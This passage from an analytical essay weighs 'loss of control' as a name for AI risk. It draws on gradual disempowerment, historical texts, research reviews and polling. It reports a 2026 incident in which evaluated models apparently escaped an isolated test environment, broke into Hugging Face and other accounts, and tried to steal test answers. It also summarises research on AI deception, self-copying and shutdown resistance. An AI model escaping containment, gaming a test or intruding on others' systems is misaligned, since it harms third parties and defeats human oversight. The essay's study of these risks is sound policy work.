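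In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating, though they could still relearn. Park and colleagues say that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but does not yet support the thresholds or the irreversibility.

Relearning a skill may still take too long to help in an emergency, a problem that *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls a "re-entry barrier". A country that decides to train new grid engineers can keep the AI running for the three years this takes, but not if the AI suddenly fails. Dependence is therefore a much greater obstacle to surviving a sudden failure than to a planned withdrawal from AI, which fits Apollo's account better than Kulveit and colleagues'.

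Suppose r, the yearly chance of recovery in the three-state model, is 0.2 during the first five years of degraded control, then drops to 0.02 because the people who remember the old way have retired. The average time to permanent loss falls from 160 years to about 98. Most slips still end in recovery within five years, but the few that last longer account for most of the permanent losses. If dependence works like this, it makes sense to put most of the effort into recovering early.

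But none of this evidence is about political power. A country could have plenty of skilled engineers and a government that needed none of them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that connects skill to political power. Sahoo argues that people delegate more because they are less efficient than AI, their abilities wither, resistance gradually becomes impossible, and the loss becomes irreversible. The studies of doctors and students support the step from delegation to lost ability, but not the later steps.

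### Whether people would notice and respond

Slow change gives people time to see what is happening, and AI could help them. If AI systems are aligned with their users, a voter could ask one whether a new law would weaken democracy, and a shareholder could ask whether a new management system would leave the owners any real say. Even a few people who got honest answers could warn the rest and help reverse the trend.

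But the warnings would have to reach people still willing to question their AI systems. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Pre-release tests that check whether any single answer could do much harm would miss this, because the influence grows with use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a formal framework for defining gradual disempowerment, which makes it harder to detect in time.

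People can also hear a warning and fail to act. Suppose every electricity company's AI predicts that in 20 years nobody will be able to run the grid by hand. Each company still saves money by not training engineers, and no company can solve the problem alone. Parliament could solve it by making all of them train engineers. But there is no world parliament to make countries act together when each risks falling behind its rivals. One of Kulveit's co-authors has argued, while admitting to being unsure, that even giving every person a faithful AI representative might not solve such problems.

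Governments have a mixed record of responding to other warnings. They acted on the ozone layer, where substitutes for the harmful chemicals were fairly cheap, but have done much less about climate change, where the alternatives cost more and the benefits of acting alone are small. Limiting the use of AI would probably be more like climate change, since the companies and countries that used AI most would gain a lot. The objection is therefore right that aligned AI could make recovery considerably more likely, but people would still need a way to make one another act.

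Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and ignore the resistance that disruptive technology tends to provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023. The professionals AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a global, permanent loss of control seems less likely.

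This criticism identifies a real gap, because r partly depends on how hard people resist. The historical examples are less encouraging than Jedlička's conclusion, since Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. People whose jobs depended on AI companies might also organise to defend them. And a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about that, resistance is most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see.

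Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute makes a more basic objection that nobody has shown the steps from a world with many powerful AI systems to one that people no longer control. Inequality might increase without humanity as a whole losing control, and AI might even make it easier for people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues do describe steps, but Gooen is right that they leave an important one open. Competition explains why a company would replace its workers, but not why those workers, who can still vote, would let the company's owners keep all the gains. For the argument to hold, people must lose their political influence before they use it to protect themselves, and whether that happens depends on rates that nobody has measured.

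*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned, but offers one person's guess that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The distinction matters for the name because the *International AI Safety Report* reserves "loss of control" for AI systems outside *anyone's* control. If a dictator or a few company owners controlled all the important AI systems, most people would have lost their influence, but somebody would still control the AI. Many gradual failures might end this way, and "loss of control" would describe them badly.

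The same post questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned AI might decide better. Perhaps it would, but people should be surer of this if they can't reverse the handover later.

### One ending, several causes

Even if gradual failures do become irreversible, they might need a different name because they have different causes. Kasirzadeh writes that decisive and accumulative risks work through "fundamentally different causal mechanisms". For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks, many bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise traces gradual loss of control to the combined effect of many actors,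 so preventing it would largely mean managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

After either a takeover by rogue AI or gradual disempowerment, people cannot get back the influence they had. After a takeover, there might be a particular system that people would have to defeat, whereas gradual disempowerment might leave only thousands of companies and offices whose AI systems did what their owners had asked.

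Defenders can reply that a shared ending is often a good enough reason for a shared name. Fires caused by arson and by faulty wiring share a name, and the same fire brigade puts them out, even though police deal with one cause and electricians with the other. Similarly, a country that kept enough engineers to run its grid by hand would be better off whether its AI rebelled, broke down or became too expensive to replace.

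Apollo's account supports a closer connection than this, because the slow process it describes makes the sudden one worse. The more a country depends on an AI system, the more damage a fault or a rebellion can do, and the harder it is to switch the system off. In the three-state model, growing dependence lowers r and may raise q. An official who studied only rogue AI would then underestimate the danger from rogue AI. This is a good reason to consider dependence and rebellion together, whatever they are called.

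But it doesn't cover everything Kulveit and colleagues fear. If people lost their jobs, their political influence and eventually their livelihoods while every AI system worked properly, better ways to contain a rogue system would not help them. Fallback engineers would help only a little, because keeping the power on would not make the government need its citizens.

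## The argument that the term was always meant broadly

One defense holds that "loss of control" has always covered gradual failures, so defenders do not need to justify applying the term to them. On this view, people who wrote about losing control of machines had dependence and inattention in mind from the beginning, and taking the term to mean a robot rebellion is a later misreading.

The claim that the term was always meant broadly is about history, so readers can check it against old texts. But it may refer to what writers intended, what definitions say, or what research and testing under the name cover, and these can differ. For example, the founders of a road safety agency may care about pedestrians, and its charter may mention them, while its staff spend the whole budget studying crashes between cars.

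### Early warnings about machines and control

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes one of two 1951 talks in which Alan Turing raised the subject. Turing imagines people keeping intelligent machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by cutting the power when it mattered, but thought people would still "feel greatly humbled". In this passage, people keep control by holding down a machine that might otherwise dominate them.

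In the other talk, Turing expected machines eventually "to take control", in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The novel includes a treatise arguing that people already spend their lives feeding and tending machines, and would die out within weeks without them. "The servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," it warns. The machines in the treatise don't have to rebel to take control, and a country that cannot turn off its electricity grid would fit the description well. Turing didn't say how much of Butler's argument to accept, though, and put more stress on how quickly machines would outstrip people's "feeble powers".

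Later readers thought the talk was about a takeover. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists the talk under "machine takeover" and ends its quotation just before Butler's name.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gives the defence much better support. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always step in and correct a machine they have built. He argued that machines work so fast that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", much as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. Control can be lost without the machine resisting. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to maximise output, and goes bankrupt with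 a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work but the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The director of the benefits agency likewise could change the tools' settings but had no figures on the families the tools were wrongly refusing.

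The article also covers machines that are hard to keep subordinate. Wiener thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master, and expected something similar as machines improved. A draughts program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. So Wiener worried about both kinds of failure, although the factory owner loses control in a matter of months rather than generations. The article says that automation leaves designers and operators with less understanding of what a machine is doing, but it doesn't describe a society that gradually forgets how to manage without machines.

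I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, took a narrower view. In 1965 he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people quoting the sentence often omit this condition. The condition concerns the machine's temperament, since people with a docile machine would apparently have nothing to fear.

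In a 1959 lecture, Good had also predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Kulveit and colleagues would regard this as the point at which people begin to lose their influence. Good saw the danger in the machines' aims rather than in people's idleness. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

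### From Russell's book to government use

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), whose subtitle refers to "the problem of control", is harder to classify. Bollinger and colleagues cite it as an example of an older view that treats loss of control as a threshold. In that view, a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or doesn't, and humanity may not survive if control is lost. They say milder and slower forms of loss of control were added to the literature more recently. That account contradicts the claim that the term was always broad.

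Their description fits most of Russell's book, which is about how to build machines that defer to people. But Russell also worries about what he calls enfeeblement. Each generation has had to learn how to run civilisation because nobody else could do it, and once machines can, people may stop bothering to learn. This closely resembles the story of the electricity grid. However, Russell raises it near the end of the book as a danger that would remain even if researchers had solved the control problem, and he suggests that the remedy is cultural rather than technical. The book therefore supports the claim that AI researchers worried about more than rebellion, but it is poor evidence that "control" was their name for the wider worry.

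In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" This refers to control of civilisation rather than of a machine, so it seems to cover a gradual drift away from human control as well as a revolt by AI systems. But the question comes last in a series, after others about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace us. It is unclear from the letter whether the question summarises these dangers or adds another.

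The British government was clearer in a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which it published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The paper describes two routes to loss of control. People might hand over important decisions because of economic and geopolitical pressure, or AI systems might actively seek influence at people's expense. The *International AI Safety Report* adopted essentially the same division in 2025, between passive and active loss of control. The discussion paper is good evidence for the defence because it shows that the phrase already had its broad meaning around the time governments began to use it. A week later, though, the Bletchley Declaration mentioned control only in connection with alignment.

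*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the fullest description of a slow loss of control. Its chapter on loss of control begins with a section called "Erosion of Control". As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition pushes companies to rely on AI, and they then need more AI to keep up with the pace it has set. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would wreck the economy, and the paper compares it to shutting down a power grid. Control passes to AI without a coup, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

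The chapter describes two other routes. Someone might deliberately release a powerful AI agent and tell it to survive and spread, or companies might automate AI research so completely that it advances faster than their safeguards. Turing's remark about "feeble powers" appears under this last heading, not under erosion.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the term shrinks. A diagram of the main threats to national security describes loss of control as a case in which "an autonomous AI system" slips away from people. A table of problems for governments to work on lists four under loss of control:

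- making current AI systems follow instructions;
- steering a population of rapidly changing AI systems while they carry out AI research;
- updating safeguards as the systems develop;
- testing the systems for unknown dangers.

None of these would do much for a society that can no longer manage without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep people in charge of military command and to preserve stability as jobs disappear, but they list those problems under military and economic strength. A reader who looked only under "loss of control" would miss these proposals for dealing with erosion.

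The texts show that the worry is old and was often broad, but "always" is an overstatement. Wiener and Turing didn't use the term. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed don't use it either, perhaps because it is new. It would be more accurate to say that the British government gave the phrase a broad meaning in 2023, and that this meaning has precedents going back to Butler.

### What the definitions say

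Definitions written since then are broad. The Singapore Consensus, the research agenda that Casper and Mindermann helped to write, uses the term to include "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that undermine control. The agenda adds that people could lose control gradually as AI gains more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

RAND's definition, by contrast, refers to situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". This can include cases where the AI doesn't resist and the overseers have simply stopped paying attention. But the AI must be autonomous, so the benefits agency's tools for scoring and sorting applications would not qualify. The Gladstone Action Plan, another American policy document, is narrower still. Its definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, is about an AI so capable that "it escapes all human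 efforts to contain its impact".

Researchers also disagree about which systems "loss of control" applies to. Some use the phrase only for superintelligent systems, while a 2022 essay by Russell requires only "a sufficiently capable machine". Some definitions are about control and others are about oversight. A person might oversee a system without being able to control it, like a passenger watching a bus driver.

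Stix and colleagues also looked for a definition in older industries. Aviation regulators can use "loss of control" to mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, car safety regulators to mean a skid, and the drug industry to mean that an infection is spreading unchecked. These uses support the defence because skids and infections don't involve outwitting anyone. But the meanings varied too much, even within a single industry, to settle what the phrase should mean for AI. Stix and colleagues add that none of these industries has yet had to deal with a technology that might itself cause a loss of control by pursuing goals.

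So both the broad and narrow readings of the term have good authority behind them. RAND's definition leaves out the benefits agency, so a defender couldn't fairly accuse a critic who had read only that definition of misreading the term.

### What research under the name covers

Even a broad definition doesn't guarantee broad research, as the review that Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 shows. They begin with four types of control over AI that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose that someone who is tired tells an AI assistant to cancel tomorrow's meetings:

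- Under **explicit control**, the assistant follows the order literally and cancels everything, including a hospital appointment.
- Under **implicit control**, it applies common sense and leaves the hospital appointment alone.
- Under **intention-based control**, it works out that the person wants a day off, and also declines any new invitations.
- Under **delegated control**, it decides for itself that the person needs a day off, without waiting for an order.

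The review defines loss of control as the failure of implicit or intention-based control. It leaves out explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe, and delegated control because it raises different problems. Excluding delegated control is awkward for the defence because, as the review explains, Yampolskiy's account implies that people who hand every decision to AI have lost control.

Uuk and colleagues then narrow the scope twice more, setting aside first passive loss of control and then any active loss that doesn't involve an AI seeking power. They write that loss of control without power-seeking "remains possible under our definition", for instance if an AI is merely unpredictable, but that it falls outside their study. They also list the missing passive and delegated cases among the study's limitations.

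The remaining list covers eight properties that an AI system might have, such as a tendency to deceive people strategically or the ability to copy itself. The 19 studies yielded 25 assessments, because some studies covered more than one property. More than half of the assessments concern strategic deception or situational awareness. Three of the reviewers rated each assessment on whether the experiment measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for six properties "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence on self-copying "speculative", since the two studies pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness "weakly implausible".

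All eight are properties of the AI. Persuasion comes closest to the passive kind of failure because it concerns an AI's effect on people, but the review doesn't cover how carefully people check an AI's work or whether they could still do the work themselves.

Widening the scope might not have been enough to change this, because the reviewers left out potentially relevant research that didn't explicitly discuss its connection to loss of control. This rule is a sensible way to keep a review manageable, but it can also unintentionally keep a field narrow. For example, a trial that measures whether doctors get worse at finding growths after using AI has little reason to mention loss of control, so a review of passive loss of control that followed the same rule would probably miss it.

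The review's headline finding also leaves out most of these limits. Uuk and colleagues specify their subject as "loss of control from power-seeking AI", but the summary gives its verdict on "loss of control" alone. An official who read only the summary might conclude that the evidence is equally weak for every kind of loss of control, though it is arguably stronger for some steps in a passive loss. Researchers have known for decades that people trust automation too much, and the study of doctors who used AI found that they lost skill. These findings don't show that anyone has permanently lost control of anything, but they come from ordinary working conditions. Uuk and colleagues rate their own evidence as weak mainly because the results might not hold in such conditions.

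The Singapore agenda has a similar gap between its definition and its proposals. The work it describes under loss-of-control risk assessment is mostly about what AI systems can do and tend to do, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, or resisting shutdown. On gradual disempowerment, the agenda says only that there is value in understanding the process and in "having informed conversations" about how to keep control of institutions.

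Casper, Mindermann and their fellow contributors do include one kind of passive loss of control. They observe that AI companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so company staff may struggle to understand or check the supervision. They want researchers to find ways to verify these AI supervisors. The proposal deals with people handing over control, but only inside the companies that build AI.

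Bollinger and colleagues go furthest in adopting the broad meaning. They hold that control can be lost slowly or suddenly, and that the loss is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, not of the model alone. They identify 12 traces an investigator could look for, and classify ten as concerning the AI's behaviour or the infrastructure it runs on and only two as concerning institutions. Their top three priorities are conversations in which users report strange behaviour, unexpected network connections, and differences between what an AI reports and what it does.

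They rate the budgets and other records that might reveal institutional drift as only moderately informative. This suggests that the emphasis on AI behaviour is there because such behaviour is easier to track, rather than because of the influence of a phrase. For example, logs show when an AI agent connects to an unfamiliar server, but there may be no record that a manager has stopped reading the agent's reports.

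Whatever the reason, most research that uses the term is narrower than the broadest definitions. This matters most to critics, who object that the tests leave out the organisation around the model. That omission still affects the benefits agency, even though Wiener was worrying about bottle factories in 1960.

### The cost of a broader meaning

A defender could accept all this and conclude that research should catch up with the definition. The trouble is that a broader term is also harder to act on. A few definitions and cases show how quickly it grows:

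| Definition | An AI copies itself and nobody can stop it | Nobody can run the grid without AI | Somebody misses a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Yes | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 wording | Yes | Arguably, if the AI is general-purpose | No |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI policy specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed complained that the term was "poorly defined to date" and covered a "very wide spectrum". In Bollinger and colleagues' own example, the term technically covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its safety restrictions and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources around the world, though the two need quite different responses.

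Suppose a government sets up an office to receive reports of loss of control. With a narrow definition, the office can hire security engineers and plan how to isolate a system that is spreading, but it may wait years for its first case and will never hear about the benefits agency. With a broad definition, it will receive thousands of reports about rude chatbots, software that nobody understands and managers who trust it too much, and the staff will need something besides the definition to tell which reports are urgent. Stix and colleagues worry that repeated alarms over minor events would also make people sceptical of the serious danger.

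The argument that the term was always meant broadly conflicts with the argument that officials need concrete scenarios. "Loss of control" is supposed to be better than "misalignment" because it directs officials to a particular kind of event. The term does this less well the more kinds of event its defenders add to answer the charge that it is too narrow.

One solution is to keep the broad term and always specify the kind. "Passive loss of control" and "loss of control from power-seeking AI" are both clear enough to plan for. But the qualifiers are easy to drop, as the summary of the October 2026 review shows.

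Graded definitions are a more ambitious solution. They let "loss of control" cover a wide range of events, including those involving a chatbot and those involving a superintelligent agent, but attach different responses to different levels. Apollo's three grades and the Institute for Security and Technology's six warning levels are both attempts at this. Medicine similarly uses the word "burn" for both kitchen accidents and emergencies, and nurses use the degree of the burn to decide what to do.

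This works fairly well for sudden events of different sizes, but slow failures are harder to grade. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their grades, and the institute's levels cover only what AI systems do. Bollinger and colleagues say that loss of control varies in timing as well as severity, but they don't propose any levels for timing. The term therefore includes gradual failures, but officials have no grade they could use to decide how to respond to them.

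A government could try to fill this gap by grading systems according to how long people would need to take over from them. In the first year after an electricity grid is automated, engineers might be able to go back to running it by hand within a day. After ten years, the companies might need six months to rehire and retrain people, and after 20 years, with nobody left to teach the work, they might need a decade. The government could set one level at a week and another at a year, and use drills to check the companies' estimates. A missed train would fall below the lowest level, because the traveller can usually catch the next one.

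Recovery time alone would not be enough. No rich country could quickly go back to connecting telephone calls by hand, and nobody thinks this is a crisis, because people can still decide what the telephone network does and change it. A useful grade would also have to measure that ability, perhaps as the time needed to make a system serve a new goal. The benefits agency's supplier wanted four years for that, so the agency would have received a bad grade long before the new government took office.

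## Whether catastrophic scenarios move lawmakers and voters

Some people defend "loss of control" because it brings concrete scenarios to mind, or because it draws attention to the worst outcomes. They presumably expect lawmakers and voters to respond, so both defences depend partly on how those groups react. Researchers and campaigners have been collecting evidence on this since 2024, and events in 2026 added a good deal more.

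It is easy to read too much into the evidence, because catastrophic scenarios can win people's attention and support without changing the law. A member of parliament might read about an AI accident and sign a letter calling for new rules, but never get to vote on any. Most of the evidence also concerns extinction or superintelligence, and very little of it compares "loss of control" with another name for the problem.

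### Briefings in Britain

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, describes how lawmakers reacted to the group's individual briefings. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, usually with a colleague, met more than 70 British parliamentarians. About a third came from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords and a third from the devolved legislatures. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had warned ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would back its strongly worded statement.

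Most of these lawmakers knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". García Martínez found that opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction prompted the question "How so?", and an adviser from a small campaign group lacked the authority to answer it convincingly. Describing an AI that escapes containment could also seem abrupt to someone who didn't know how AI systems work.

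Beginning with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority worked better. Lawmakers would read the list of signatories, sometimes stopping at a name they knew, and then want to hear what had worried these people. García Martínez similarly supported the idea of loss of control by citing the *International AI Safety Report* and a speech by the British technology secretary. Experiments in which Apollo Research observed AI models scheming also helped.

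García Martínez's account only partly supports the defence of concrete scenarios. She says lawmakers listen because of who is worried, and the scenario then explains the worry. This is one adviser's impression of her own meetings, and nobody tested it by alternating the two openings and counting the signatures that followed each.

The campaign has since grown. lgonza and a co-author report on the Effective Altruism Forum that 125 parliamentarians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures, had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three. The increase might reflect a better pitch, more news about AI, or a longer list of colleagues who had already signed.

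The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and cheapest. Its authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism.

Their figures imply that ControlAI recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, since only about half of the Westminster signatories are MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Britain's membership of the EU, recruited 87 in about 12 months from March 2011. ControlAI's record is still impressive, because it started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject few people had heard of, while the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause. But it isn't clear that warnings of extinction win over MPs faster than other subjects do.

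It is also unclear what the signatories were agreeing to. In the statement, they report that experts have called preventing extinction a global priority, say that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The statement doesn't describe a scenario or mention loss of control. An MP who wanted tougher rules for technology companies could sign without thinking much about extinction. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting may also have been more sympathetic than those who ignored the invitation.

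The results lgonza counts are two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which the Commons had not considered when the post appeared. Ministers have far more influence over legislation than backbenchers, but between late 2024 and the end of 2025 they held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

It may be too early to call this a failure. In another of the eight campaigns, Friends of the Earth began pushing for a climate law in May 2005, and parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years later, in November 2008. ControlAI had been campaigning for less than half that long. But Friends of the Earth had a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

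### Which messages voters prefer

Voters seem less receptive than the parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose from each set the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

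Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, this held for every demographic group, but the detailed results are a little more mixed, and existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced ranking shows which messages people prefer, not whether the messages persuade them. Even if all 18 messages had made people want to sign a petition, one theme would still have finished last. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, and poor wording might have done the same for existential risk.

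Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and appealed most to older people and Trump voters. So voters don't seem to dismiss every catastrophic scenario. They may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a weapon than an AI system that nobody can stop.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they had already concluded from psychology and earlier surveys that such messages work badly, and they describe the test as validation. Their explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty relating to events unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for messages about AI.

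Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low up to September 2025, and even the Bletchley summit had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, but this suggests that the death made more people curious about regulation than any warning about the future had.

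They therefore propose that campaigners start with harms people already recognise, rather than with loss of control. Campaigners would use the resulting pressure to win independent audits, testing before release and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that politicians might stop at something narrower, such as age limits for chatbots. An age limit would do nothing about a system that resists shutdown, or about a benefits agency that cannot redirect its tools.

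### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of "loss of control" fear that dramatic scenarios make people neglect other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a similar fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. Some people read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, how much they would matter, or some combination of the three.

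The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Whatever they had read, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The results on distraction were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

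These findings weaken the critics' case less than they might appear to. The immediate harms in the experiments were ones such as bias and job losses, not people slowly losing the ability to change course. And even if reading about extinction doesn't make anyone worry less about bias, institutions have limited time. A parliamentary committee that spends all ten of its yearly hearings on rogue AI has none left for other harms, however much its members worry about them.

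In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans versions of neutral articles about AI that either did or didn't describe it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including their views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

Another 97 people read articles about AI's catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety testing works. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues infer that readers may be more sensitive to what a text says than to its style. If so, a briefing that replaced "loss of control" with "misalignment" but kept the same examples might have a similar effect. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested other words on other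 people, and only within a single session. Hearing a name for ten years could still shape what officials notice.

### Support for control in opinion polls

Large majorities of American voters support the idea of keeping AI under control when a pollster asks. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The results on control were:

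| Statement | All voters who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% | 84% | 83% |

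The second question is unusual because it names loss of control. However, it combines a claim about the risk with a demand that Congress act, and the survey didn't ask some respondents the same question about misalignment instead. It is also easy to agree with a statement that mentions no drawbacks, such as one saying that a dangerous machine should have an off switch.

When survey respondents had to choose between policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 per cent to 21. Their answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the other option was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent when the other option included safeguards.

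The poll found that voters in both parties already wanted an off switch in June 2026, before either of the events that alarmed Congress later that summer. If Congress had not acted by then, voter opposition was probably not the reason, but voters may have had other priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey from the previous summer in which people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

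### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating some of its most advanced models in an isolated environment. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Without being told to, the models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Safety researchers had long warned about this kind of incident.

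According to a statement from the House Homeland Security Democrats, the models also got into accounts on other companies' services before people discovered and stopped them. Because people stopped them, the incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. It comes much closer than the wiped database, though, because the models left the environment they were supposed to stay in and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

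Experts disagreed about what to call the case. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that it should make people take loss of control seriously. In the same article, Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it a warning shot about misalignment. Both terms fit, and the facts were alarming whichever one was used.

The incident also allowed an unplanned comparison of how people respond to facts and to predictions. That summer, the research firm Engagious was running focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. It used dial tests, in which participants record their reactions moment by moment as they listen. In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings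 from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

In the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that earlier groups had treated as speculation seemed plausible to these participants, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable.

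The comparison is only suggestive, because the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The findings are also descriptions rather than scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

In the first round, participants also supported all six safeguards Engagious tested, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. So a frightening scenario may not be necessary to win support for a safeguard, though it might still make people care enough to demand one.

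After hearing about the real incident, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. These references may not support critics' claim that the phrase "loss of control" makes people picture a rebellious machine. The new script itself mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, and a true story about AI models breaking out of a test would probably remind people of such films whatever anyone called it.

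García Martínez's experience in Britain may not contradict the failure of the three executives, because the list she showed lawmakers also included independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. She would point to them when a lawmaker suspected the companies of exaggerating to attract investment. Some American voters may have had the same suspicion and had nobody there to answer it.

### How Congress responded to the incident

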